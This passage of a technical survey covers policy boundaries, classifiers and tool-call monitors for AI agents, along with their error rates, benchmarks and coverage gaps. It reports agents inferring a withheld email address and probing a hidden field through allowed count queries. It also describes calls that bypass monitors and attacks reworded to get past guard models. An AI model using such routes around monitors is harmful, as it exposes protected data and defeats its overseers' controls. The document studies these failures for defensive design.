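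OBPE starts from the case of an agent that has to summarise one engineering project but holds a credential that opens many. It places a boundary between the agent and the system that stores the data. A connector translates each tool call into typed terms (labelled values of known kinds) for the caller, action, resource, records and fields. A policy can then refer to "the assignee field of issues in this project" without interpreting free text. The boundary can deny a call, hold it for someone else to decide, narrow it before it runs, or remove records and fields from the response before the model receives them.

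For each call, the data owner's policy sets the most any agent may do. The agent's builder can add a second policy, which can only narrow the owner's. Suppose the owner allows listings of up to 500 issues with their title, status and assignee. The agent's policy limits listings to 100 issues from the caller's own team and allows the title, status and description. The agent receives up to 100 of the team's issues, with only the title and status. It doesn't get the description because the owner never granted it.

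The boundary combines such restrictions by requiring records to meet every condition, taking the smaller cap and keeping only the fields on both lists. Millstone and colleagues prove that the rules give the same decision in whatever order the software reads them, because none of these operations depends on order. They also prove that an agent's policy can never widen the owner's grant, because none of the operations can produce more than it started with. Foundry has no such limit, since an agent's settings there replace the model's.

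The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The platform identifies the agent without relying on anything the agent writes, and every request and response crosses the boundary.
- The policies, the description of the data and any outside facts stay fixed during a decision, and a call without the owner's permission fails.
- The connector really does combine the agent's query with the policy's conditions, or else refuses the call.
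- Leaving a field out of an update leaves the stored value unchanged.
- A held call waits without running, and an approval applies only to the exact call that the approver reviewed.

A connector also needs a reliable description of what each tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared what they return. Terminal commands are even harder to describe, because one line of shell script can read, copy and upload a file without naming any of those actions. *Tether* (2026) infers actions such as "read" or "upload" from the requests that a running command makes to the operating system and the network.

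### What the OBPE test found

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version on mock copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work requests. They ran each of 71 tasks three times in each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

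When the prompt contained six data-handling rules, 57.6% of trials failed, and adding OBPE lowered this to 0.2%. Some groups of related tasks were much larger than others. When each group counted equally, the estimated reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

The comparison with later checks is more informative than the headline figure. Adding the prompt rules to a bare agent cut exact disclosures in the final answer from 27.5% to 3.7%, but only reduced the share of trials in which protected data reached the model from 55.1% to 52.1%. On one of the four models, the researchers also tested a second language model that reviewed each message the agent wrote. OBPE had no failures there, but the reviewer set-up failed in 58.6% of trials because the tools had already returned the data or made the change by the time the reviewer received a message.

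The loss of useful work is harder to judge. The agent did what the request asked in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%, according to a language model that graded the results. Part of that drop was intended, since the policy was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. But only five tasks contained a call that should have passed unchanged, too few to estimate a false positive rate for ordinary work. The researchers also wrote the tasks and policies, and had an interest in the outcome.

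Two kinds of failure illustrate Schneider's limit on inference. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the answer contained an exact email address that the boundary had kept from the model. The agents had worked it out from a visible name and the domain's usual address format. In another trial, an agent used queries that the policy allowed to filter records by a hidden email field, and reported how many rows matched each guess.

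An assumption also failed during the test when the mock system mishandled the combined query in 116 trials of the main comparison, broadening a filter in 65 of them. The proofs did not apply to those trials, which shows how a fault outside the policy engine can remove a guarantee. Without those trials, the reduction is 40.5 points, barely different from the full result.

### A correct path can carry a wrong score

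These proofs cover the step from evidence to verdict. They don't establish that the evidence is accurate. Suppose an email addressed to the wrong company includes a summary containing a customer's bank details, and the classifier scores the summary 0.3. The policy engine correctly finds that 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the host sends the email and discloses the bank details, even though every check ran and nobody tampered with anything.

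Machine-checked proofs don't protect a monitor from bad data or an incomplete policy. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor for tool calls whose core functions have such proofs. If an attacker takes over the company directory, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still accept the wrong address. It also can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy.

OBPE makes a similar distinction. Removing a whole field guarantees that its value is absent from that response, while searching the remaining text for patterns that look like passwords is only a best effort. Even so, adding this pattern masking as the last layer in the test reduced the failure rate by a further 11.5 percentage points. A company will often need checks of this kind, and the guarantees that apply to the path don't cover how often those checks will be wrong.

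### How small error rates add up

Assume that each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate items, and that an error at one check makes an error at another no more or less likely. The chance that a legitimate job meets at least one wrong block in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

For the eleven checkpoints in the email example this comes to about 5%, and for 200 checks to 63%. An assistant can reach 200 checks with about 50 tool calls, because each extra call adds four checkpoints, two around the tool and two around the model call that follows. Lowering the chance to 5% for a job of that length would require a false positive rate of about 0.026%, or one wrong block in 3,900 legitimate items.

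The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of jobs involve something that causes classifier errors, such as a customer whose surname is also a drug, and that in those jobs each check wrongly blocks 10% of items. In all other jobs there are no errors. The average is still 0.5%, but only about 5% of jobs have a wrong block. Each of those jobs has about 20 and probably never finishes. A company that knows only the average rate can't tell these two situations apart.

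The next calculation concerns how many blocks are right. Assume that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that the check catches 90% of dangerous actions, with the same 0.5% false positive rate. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the check stops 90 of them. It also stops about 500 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. So about 15% of its blocks are right. In general, with *b* for the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

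share of blocks that are right = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Better recall hardly helps. Even if a check caught all 100 dangerous actions, only 17% of its blocks would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.09% would raise that share to half.

This is why results on a test set full of attacks can mislead. In the invented example used earlier to explain thresholds, 50 of every 1,000 emails broke the rules. With a false positive rate of 2% and a recall of 90%, 70% of the check's blocks would be correct. If only one email in 1,000 broke the rules, 4% of its blocks would be correct at the same error rates.

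A company can improve these odds by choosing where the check runs. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled appeared irreversible. Suppose that 800 of 100,000 actions are irreversible and that these include all 100 dangerous ones. A check on those 800 alone would stop 90 dangerous actions and wrongly block three or four legitimate ones, so about 96% of its blocks would be right. Results in practice will be worse, since some dangerous actions are reversible and legitimate payments may look more like attacks than file edits do. Even so, moving the check may spare employees more wrongful interruptions than improving the classifier would.

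### Several checks in a row

As Schneider showed, monitors that run in tandem enforce all of their rules at once. If any of several classifiers can block an item, a dangerous item has to get past every one of them, but so does a legitimate item. With independent errors, the miss rates multiply:

- combined false negative rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂
- combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂)

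A company can instead require two classifiers to agree before it blocks an action. The figures below are for the same 100,000 actions, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% for every check.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions stopped, of 100 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 99,900 | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Two checks, either can block | 99 | 997 | 9% |
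| Three checks, any can block | 99.9 | 1,491 | 6% |
| Two checks, both must agree | 81 | 2.5 | 97% |

Real classifiers rarely err independently. Two guard models trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same attacks, and an attacker who can try many wordings will look for one that gets past both. If the second check misses 80% of what the first one missed, instead of 10%, letting either check block stops 92 dangerous actions, not 99. That is only two more than the first check stops alone. If the second check also repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, requiring both to agree before blocking still blocks about 300 legitimate actions, not two or three.

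Adding a check that uses different evidence is therefore better. A list of approved recipients can be wrong, but not for the same reasons as a classifier that reads the email. The OBPE test gives some support for this. On one model, controls on whole records protected 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised that to 69.4%, masking field values and guarding updates to 88.6%, and pattern masking to 100%. Each layer protected data that the earlier ones couldn't, such as a password inside a permitted field.

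### Where to set the threshold

Whether 500 wrong blocks are a fair price for stopping 90 dangerous actions depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C_fp be the cost of a wrong block, C_fn the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that an action is harmful, given all the evidence. Blocking the action has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, since it does damage only if the action was legitimate. Allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

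*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a miss does 200 units of harm. If a wrong block does 1 unit, perhaps because an employee clicks a button and carries on, the company should block at any probability above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a wrong block does 20 units, perhaps because it stops an overnight job until the morning, the threshold rises to 20/220, or about 9%. The same classifier needs different thresholds for an assistant with someone watching and for one that works alone.

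A classifier's score usually isn't a probability, so it can't be used directly as *p* in this rule. In the earlier example, a flag from the single check means a 15% chance of harm, whatever the classifier's score. That is above both thresholds, so blocking is the better choice in either case. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the same flag means a chance of less than 2%. Blocking is then still the better choice when the loss from a wrong block is 1, but not when it is 20. A company that copies a score cutoff from a business where dangerous actions are more common will therefore block too much.

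The same costs can rank the arrangements in the table. These are the total costs for 100,000 actions, assuming independent errors and a cost of 200 for each miss.

| Arrangement | If a wrong block costs 1 | If a wrong block costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| One check | 2,500 | 11,990 |
| Two checks, either can block | 1,200 | 20,130 |
| Three checks, any can block | 1,510 | 29,840 |
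| Two checks, both must agree | 3,800 | 3,850 |

Adding a second check that can block by itself halves the total harm when wrong blocks do little harm. When wrong blocks do a lot of harm, the same addition makes the system slightly worse than having no check, even though it stops 99 of the 100 dangerous actions. That result depends on the assumed figures, but a team that counts only the attacks it stops would miss it.

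Instead of allowing or blocking an action, a system can escalate it to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is always right, and the losses are 2 for a review, 200 for a miss and 20 for a wrong block, escalation has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the action should be blocked is between 1% and 90%. Below 1%, allowing the action has a lower expected loss, and above 90%, blocking it does. Reviewers do make mistakes, so the range for escalation is narrower than this calculation suggests. Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers can end up approving actions without checking them.

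Under this rule, a host whose classifier breaks should let actions through until the classifier recovers, rather than fail closed. Without the classifier, the host has only the general rate of danger to go on, which is one in 1,000 in this example. That 0.1% is below even the 0.5% threshold. The argument fails if an attacker can cause the outage, because actions during an outage are then more dangerous than usual. It also fails for an action such as a large payment, where the harm from a miss may be far above 200. For ordinary file reads, though, failing closed may well do more harm than it prevents.

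### The time a cascade takes

Let *t*₁ be the time that a cascade's quick check takes, *t*₂ the time of its slower follow-up, and *f* now the share of all items that the quick check flags. Unflagged items take *t*₁ and flagged items take *t*₁ + *t*₂, so the mean is

(1 − *f*) × *t*₁ + *f* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) = *t*₁ + *f* × *t*₂

If a quick check takes 0.2 seconds and flags 10% of items for a slow check that takes another 3 seconds, the mean time per item is 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 seconds. Checking 200 items in a row then takes 100 seconds on average, compared with 600 seconds for running only the slow check on every item. The wait is uneven, since 90% of items take 0.2 seconds and the flagged 10% take 3.2 seconds.

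This saving increases misses, because the slow check never receives what the quick one lets through. If the quick check catches 98% of dangerous items and the slow one confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 88%. The quick check should therefore flag more items than necessary and leave the slow one to clear the false alarms. If catching more attacks means flagging 20% of items instead of 10%, the mean time rises to 0.8 seconds.

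The share of emails that get flagged also depends on the assistant's work. An assistant that answers patients' letters might have half its emails flagged for personal data, and the same two checks would then take 1.7 seconds on average.

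## Benchmark tests of classifiers and tool-call checks

A company can't calculate a classifier's error rates in advance, so researchers usually measure them with a benchmark. They run the classifier on items that people have already labelled and count its mistakes. The result depends on how the classifier was made and which items the researchers chose.

### How companies get their classifiers

The provider of a built-in detector defines its categories, such as violence or self-harm. The customer can usually choose the categories and the threshold, sometimes as a severity level, but can't change the definitions. The detector also lacks company-specific information, such as which suppliers a company has approved.

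An organisation can build a classifier for its own rules in three ways, the simplest of which is a list of keywords or patterns. A pattern for sixteen-digit numbers will quickly find payment card numbers in outgoing email, and anyone can see why an item matched, but it will also match sixteen-digit order numbers.

The organisation can instead write its policy in ordinary language and give it to a language model along with each item. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a beta product that does this, with policies of up to 5,000 characters. One sample policy blocks requests for a support assistant to compare the company's product with a rival's. It allows questions from customers who use both products and only want help with configuration, which a keyword filter would block. Databricks recommends defining each trigger narrowly, using a separate check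 for each policy and including examples of messages that should pass.

Databricks also supplies five ready-made checks, for risks such as personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). They work the same way, except that Databricks writes the prompt. The model returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence between 0 and 1, but the gateway blocks on any flag, regardless of confidence. So a customer who gets too many wrong blocks can't raise a threshold and has to rewrite the policy or change the model.

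The third way is to train a classifier on the organisation's own labelled cases. Staff have to label hundreds or thousands of past items and retrain the classifier when the rules change, but a small trained model can classify an item in hundredths of a second.

### Calibration and a trial without blocking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its record. When it is 90% sure, it should be right about 90% of the time. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort items into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of items:

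expected calibration error = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a classifier assigns 95% confidence to its labels for 800 emails and gets 95% of them right, but assigns 80% confidence to its labels for another 200 and gets only 60% right. The first group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the calibration error is the second group's share of the emails (0.2) times its gap (0.2), or 4%. A company needs this error to be low before it can use the confidence scores as probabilities in the cost rule for thresholds.

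The emails in this test must be held out from the classifier's training. A classifier does better on items it has trained on, and even a few repeats can inflate its score. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, found and removed 28 prompts that appeared in both the training and test files for a classifier of Chinese legal-compliance questions. Chen split 3,551 items into 70% for training, 15% for choosing the threshold and 15% for the final test. Chen chose the threshold that minimised errors on the second portion, with an extra penalty for each false alarm and a limit on the average delay.

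Held-out test items come from past data, so the last step before a check blocks anything is a trial on live traffic. Databricks has a "Log" mode that runs the check and records the result without blocking anything. Staff can then read what it flagged, count the mistakes and revise the policy.

A trial of this kind measures wrong blocks much better than misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check catches 90% of them, staff would have to read about 10,000 unflagged actions to find one miss. To measure its miss rate, a company therefore also has to plant test attacks.

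When a check times out, Databricks lets the item pass in Log mode but blocks it once the check is enforced, so a team has to count timeouts as wrong blocks.

### Can a model follow a policy it has just read?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 general language models and 5 guard models that accept a custom policy. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. Each policy has about 20 rules, and the model must name exactly the ones that the conversation broke.

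At the easiest level, each rule stands alone, though some concern the topic of the conversation without applying to it. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, a rule against sending out home addresses might not apply to an approved courier. The hardest level expresses the policy in invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, named the exact set in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels.

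These scores understate how well the models would perform in many uses. If a model judged 20 rules independently and got each one right 97% of the time, it would get all 20 right in 54% of cases. On the same assumption, the other two scores correspond to about 95% and 90% per rule. A model that names four of five broken rules would still block the item. The exact set matters when rules lead to different verdicts, such as redaction and denial. In that case, the drop from 54% to 35% is a concern for companies whose policies have many exceptions. The invented concepts at the hardest level are probably stranger than anything in a real company's policy. Language models generated the conversations and rules, although experts reviewed them.

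Real posts are a better test of ordinary use. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They compared giving a model the network's written policy, about 3,000 words long, with giving it a set of past moderation decisions to generalise from.

Majumdar and colleagues score the models by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

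F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with past decisions. Using past decisions roughly tripled its time and cost, and made open-weight models more than six times slower.

The wording of the policy made a larger difference. Models that received only the names and descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. The full policy added little processing time, with one open model handling 49 posts a minute instead of 61. Databricks tells customers that a few examples improve consistency more reliably than longer instructions. Both findings can be true, because Databricks recommends adding examples to a policy, while the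 Bluesky study used them in place of one. Only the study gives measurements, and they support writing out the exceptions first.

Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on the same random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model from which Meta built it, and supplying the full Bluesky policy didn't close the gap. Meta designed the first Llama Guard to take a written policy as part of its input, so this suggests that a guard model can accept a new policy and still largely apply the categories from its training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this directly by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict flips. A company could run the same kind of test on a few dozen of its own emails before relying on a guard model.

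### Slow judges and fast classifiers

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers should handle difficult cases better than a small classifier, but the reasoning takes time. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared small classifiers, commercial services and general language models on harmless prompts and on attacks. They tested each general model with a simple instruction, a detailed one, and one that required step-by-step reasoning.

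The study reports weighted F1 scores, not false positive and false negative rates. Rough rates can still be worked out for a test set with only one kind of item. If every item is harmless, then every item that the check passes is a correct pass, so precision is 1 and

share passed correctly = F1 / (2 − F1)

The same formula gives the share caught when every item is an attack. The table applies it to PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and SAGE, a set of harmful requests. It assumes that every PHTest prompt is in fact harmless and every SAGE request is in fact harmful. The times cover the averages from both halves of the study.

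| Check | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 99% | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 14% | 0.20 |
| OpenAI moderation | 19% | 28% | 0.26–0.28 |
| Enkrypt AI service | 15% | 18% | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 19% | 0.96–1.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instruction | 7% | 14% | 0.42–0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 30% | 3% | 1.84–1.86 |
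| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple instruction | 23% | 4% | 2.16–2.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 3% | 7.88–8.59 |

Azure flagged no harmless prompts, but it flagged almost nothing in either set, so this result doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. A different severity setting might have changed both figures. With reasoning, Gemini caught more attacks but wrongly flagged four times as many harmless prompts. Reasoning roughly quadrupled the time Claude took and changed little else. Running an 8.6-second check at all eleven checkpoints in the supplier email example would add more than a minute and a half to one request.

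Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in safety reduces usefulness or speed. Their figures support this when a single model is made stricter, but not when a buyer is choosing between products. On these two sets, Bedrock was faster than OpenAI's service and made fewer errors of both kinds. On another set, of ordinary ChatGPT prompts, Bedrock's low score implies, by the same formula, that it flagged about 94% of them. A buyer who tested products on only one set could easily pick the wrong one.

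The study's general models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates are a poor guide to current judges. Small classifiers answered in about 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, and the difference in speed is more likely to hold for newer models, because a judge that writes out its reasoning has to generate that text before it can answer. Another weakness is that the two fastest checks both came from Enkrypt AI, the company that employs all five researchers. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guardrails, reports recall and false positive rates separately, which is more useful to a company than a combined score.

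### What training on local cases can achieve

Some organisations routinely receive harmless prompts that look harmful. A compliance department, for example, will receive questions such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of Chinese law. The person asking wants to know the law, even though the question contains words associated with an offence.

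Chen collected such questions and real violations, had two specialists label each item, and tested several classifiers on 607 items that none of them had been trained on. The general model had no training on compliance cases, and COGNIT-Guard's main model is the same model after it was trained on them.

| Classifier | Legitimate questions flagged, of 238 | Violations missed, of 369 |
|---|---|---|
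| General model without local training | 85 (35.7%) | 57 (15.4%) |
| Older classifier based on word frequencies | 14 (5.9%) | 14 (3.8%) |
| COGNIT-Guard's main model | 1 (0.4%) | 6 (1.6%) |

Training reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. A second general model did even worse before training, flagging 215 of the 238 legitimate questions. It encodes the question and the safety rule separately, so it can't weigh a word like "crime" against the phrase "does this constitute". After a few seconds of training its final layers, it flagged none of the legitimate questions and missed 10 violations.

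The main model working alone produced the only false alarm in the table. Chen deployed a cascade, in which the word-frequency classifier examines every question and passes it to the main model only when it is less than 70% sure. If the classifier confidently flags a legitimate question or clears one it should have flagged, nothing corrects the error. In an offline test at this 70% threshold, the cascade wrongly flagged 2.5% of legitimate questions, six times the main model's rate. Raising the threshold to 80% removed those false alarms but increased the share of questions sent to the main model from 8% to 34%.

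Chen also ran the cascade live on 130 items, and it flagged none of the 48 legitimate ones. A sample this small can't rule out a false positive rate of 6%, so 2.5% is a better estimate for the deployed design than zero or 0.4%.

The cascade was only slightly faster, averaging 41.6 milliseconds compared with about 50.6 if every question had gone straight to the main model. The first classifier took 38.9 milliseconds. The main model took 21.8 on its specialised chip, but sending a question there took another 28.8. Saving nine milliseconds hardly justifies six times as many false alarms, although the cascade also leaves the chip free for other work.

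Training lowered the classifier's accuracy outside its own field, from 60.3% to 56.8% on 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese. Adding 458 general examples to the training data raised it to 65.1%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 67%, because 1,406 of the questions were safe. An organisation that trains a classifier on its own cases should therefore also keep a built-in detector for everything else.

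### Blocking tool calls by their content

The simplest check on tool calls looks for dangerous text in the inputs. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built a system that pauses each call before it runs. It extracts all text from the inputs, including text in nested fields, and compares it with 22 patterns, which cover things like destructive database commands, passwords and personal data. The system then applies the company's own policies and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to answer.

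AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 legitimate calls, or 1.2%. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local machine, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than 15 milliseconds for 95% of calls. An agent that made 50 tool calls would be delayed by less than half a second in total, not counting any wait for a person to respond.

A perfect score on 48 attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true miss rate is *m*, and the attacks are independent, the chance of no misses is

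(1 − *m*)⁴⁸

A check that misses 6% of attacks would still catch all 48 in the test about 5% of the time, so the result can't exclude a miss rate that high at the usual 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the 48 resemble the attacks a company will face. The researchers took them from documented techniques, which the patterns also describe, and they acknowledge that the system may miss new variants. Because AEGIS is open source, an attacker can read the patterns before wording an attack.

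The false positive rate has a similar problem. All six wrongly blocked calls were database queries that joined two conditions with OR, such as a search for customers in Leeds or York, which one pattern treats as a sign of an attack. An agent that writes sales reports might trigger this pattern often, while one that only reads files never would. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the affected tool, but here that would weaken the check on the tool through which an attack on the database would arrive.

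Content patterns also can't show whether a tool call serves the user's request. In the supplier email example, the supplier's address and the one planted in the customer's file have the same form.

### Blocking tool calls by their origin

A check can instead depend on where each input came from. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill in a fixed set of fields for each proposed call, such as whether the recipient came from the user or from something the agent read. It then applies fixed rules to those fields to decide whether the call can proceed. Some rules limit the agent to the tools its task needs. Others bar certain actions whatever the task, or require a step such as the user's approval first. In the example, a rule could deny the second email because its recipient came from the file.

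Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of tools would be slow. The researchers had GPT-5.5 propose them over ten rounds, using descriptions of the tools, harmless tasks and attacks that had got through. After each round, a program called a solver searched for any combination of field values that would satisfy the rules but still violate a security requirement. People also reviewed the rules. The solver can't check whether the language model fills in the fields correctly, so a mislabelled recipient could still get past flawless rules.

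The researchers tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which an agent does office work and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. AgentDyn is harder for a check based on origin because its legitimate tasks often require the agent to take a recipient or other target from what it has read. In the table, the first figure in each pair is without a check and the second is with ActGov. Task figures are for runs without an attack.

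| Agent's model | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% → 66.7% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 6.9% → 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.1% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% → 60.0% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 6.1% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7% → 43.3% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 3.6% → 0% |

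ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but most of them would have failed without it. With DeepSeek on AgentDyn, it prevented about 8 successful attacks per 100 attempts and reduced the number of completed tasks by about 17 per 100. If one task in 100 contained an attack, then over 10,000 tasks ActGov would prevent 8 successful attacks and lose nearly 1,700 tasks, or about 210 lost tasks for each successful attack prevented. That trade-off is worthwhile if an attack would empty a bank account, but not if it would add a false entry to a calendar. With Qwen on the same benchmark, ActGov did not reduce the completion of tasks without an attack, so a company would have to measure the loss with its own model.

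A low attack success rate is not enough to judge a defence by. In the researchers' versions, two of the rival defences, CaMeL and ACE, allowed no successful attacks on AgentDyn but also completed none of the tasks.

The rules also transferred poorly between benchmarks. Rules built for AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules built for AgentDyn. When the rules built for AgentDyn were used on AgentDojo, completion fell to 22%. A company that bought a ready-made set of rules would probably have to rebuild much of it. Human review and the extra rounds seem to have mattered too. Without the review and with half as many rounds, completion on AgentDyn was between 28% and 53%, depending on which model wrote the rules.

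### Calls that never reach the check

Both tests covered only calls that reached the check. AEGIS offers no defence against calls made outside the software it monitors, and the ActGov study assumes that no action can bypass validation. The share of all dangerous actions that a check stops is the share that reaches it multiplied by the share of those that it catches. If half of all dangerous actions reach a check and it catches 94% of them, it stops 47% of the total.

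In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured only coverage. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from no control to one in the operating system kernel. They worked out on paper which routes each arrangement should cover. Then they ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each arrangement, without a language model, and compared the control's records with an independent record from the operating system. An action counted as checked only if the control had made a decision about it. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action, because a control that had started but wasn't yet working would have produced false gaps in coverage.

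The gaps depend on where the control sits. A gateway between the agent and its tools covers only the calls that pass through it, as the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit did in these runs. A control inside the agent's own software covers more tool calls, but not actions that start outside the normal process for calling tools. According to the analysis on paper, only a control in the operating system covers five of the 15 routes. Combining a gateway with a control inside the agent provides more information for each decision, but doesn't cover those five routes.

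An operating-system control has the widest coverage in principle, but it receives file names and network addresses, not the user's request or the name of the tool. It may therefore record that a program opened a file but be unable to tell whether the employee asked for it. The control that the researchers ran also covered less than it could have from its position, making decisions on 7 of the 15 actions and missing the rest, including all the tool calls.

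The runs used only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the analysis is untested. A route can count as "checked" even if the control decides wrongly. A company can still use the method to find out what a vendor's control covers before asking how accurate the control is. If a route has no check, the company can often close it, for example by blocking direct network access, as two of the gateway arrangements did.

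### Base rates, long sessions and the cost of a wrong block

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of dangerous items than real traffic does. For example, *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests for policy violations on 59,997 pairs of agent actions and policies, balanced between violations and non-violations.

The Bluesky study suggests that error rates vary between sets of posts. Majumdar and colleagues ran the same models with the same policy on four sets of 1,000 posts. The last column below is calculated from their figures for Gemini 3.5.

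| Posts | Unsafe, according to people | Flags that were right | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 55% | 1.5% |
| Similar to posts that Bluesky had labelled | 34.6% | 80% | 12% |
| Labelled by Bluesky's own system | 83.7% | 88% | 68% |
| From verified organisations | 0% | no flags | 0% |

Gemini's precision was highest on the posts that Bluesky had labelled, where its false positive rate was also highest. The safe posts in this set were ones that Bluesky's own system had mislabelled, and Gemini wrongly flagged about two thirds of them. Depending on the set of posts, a vendor could truthfully quote a false positive rate of 0%, 1.5%, 12% or 68% for the same model. Only the random set estimates performance on the network as a whole, and it contained just 27 unsafe posts. Gemini caught about 18 of them, which is compatible with a true recall of about 48% to 81%.

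Long sessions are another weak point. The evaluating model in Databricks' product receives only the latest user message or the latest answer, so it can't detect a request that escalates gradually over several turns. A test made of single messages would never reveal this. AgentDyn has longer tasks and more tools than AgentDojo, so comparing results on the two benchmarks gives some idea of how longer work affects a tool-call check. With a rival defence called Progent, a DeepSeek agent completed 82% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but only 22% on AgentDyn. Without any defence, it completed 88% and 77%, so the harder tasks explain only a small part of the drop with Progent.

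If AEGIS wrongly blocked 1.2% of calls and these errors were independent, an agent making 50 calls would have about a 45% chance of at least one wrong block. A test on 500 separate calls can't show whether the errors cluster instead.

F1 also counts a wrong block that an employee can clear at once the same as one that stops an overnight job. The share of tasks completed measures lost work better, but still crudely. An agent that stops after emailing three of five suppliers gets the same score as one that never started, even though someone then has to find out which two didn't get the email.

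## Timing a check on a response that is still being written

Most of the benchmark timings are for checks on finished text. Most chat products, however, stream the response, showing each token as soon as the model produces it, and people expect to start reading at once. A company that checks the response therefore has to choose how much of it to hold back, and for how long.

### Four arrangements and their delays

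Suppose a model takes 8 seconds to write a 400-token response, at 20 milliseconds per token, and a check takes 0.3 seconds regardless of the text's length. The host can hold the whole response until it passes the check. It can release the response in chunks, checking each one first. It can show each token immediately while checks run, and stop or retract the text if a check flags it. Or it can show everything and check only afterwards.

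| Arrangement | First words appear | Last words appear | Text shown before a flag can stop it | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | 8.3 s | 8.3 s | None | 1 |
| Release checked chunks of 50 tokens | 1.3 s | 8.3 s | Earlier chunks that passed | 8 |
| Show it and check alongside | 0.02 s | 8 s | About 15 tokens past the harmful one | Up to 400 |
| Check only afterwards | 0.02 s | 8 s | All 400 tokens | 1 |

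With *n* tokens in a chunk, *g* for the time per token and *r* for the time per check, the first words appear after

*n* × *g* + *r*

With chunks of 50 tokens, the first chunk arrives after 50 × 0.02 + 0.3 = 1.3 seconds. The model keeps writing during each check, so the other chunks follow one second apart and the last arrives at 8.3 seconds. If the model had to pause for every check, the response would take 10.4 seconds.

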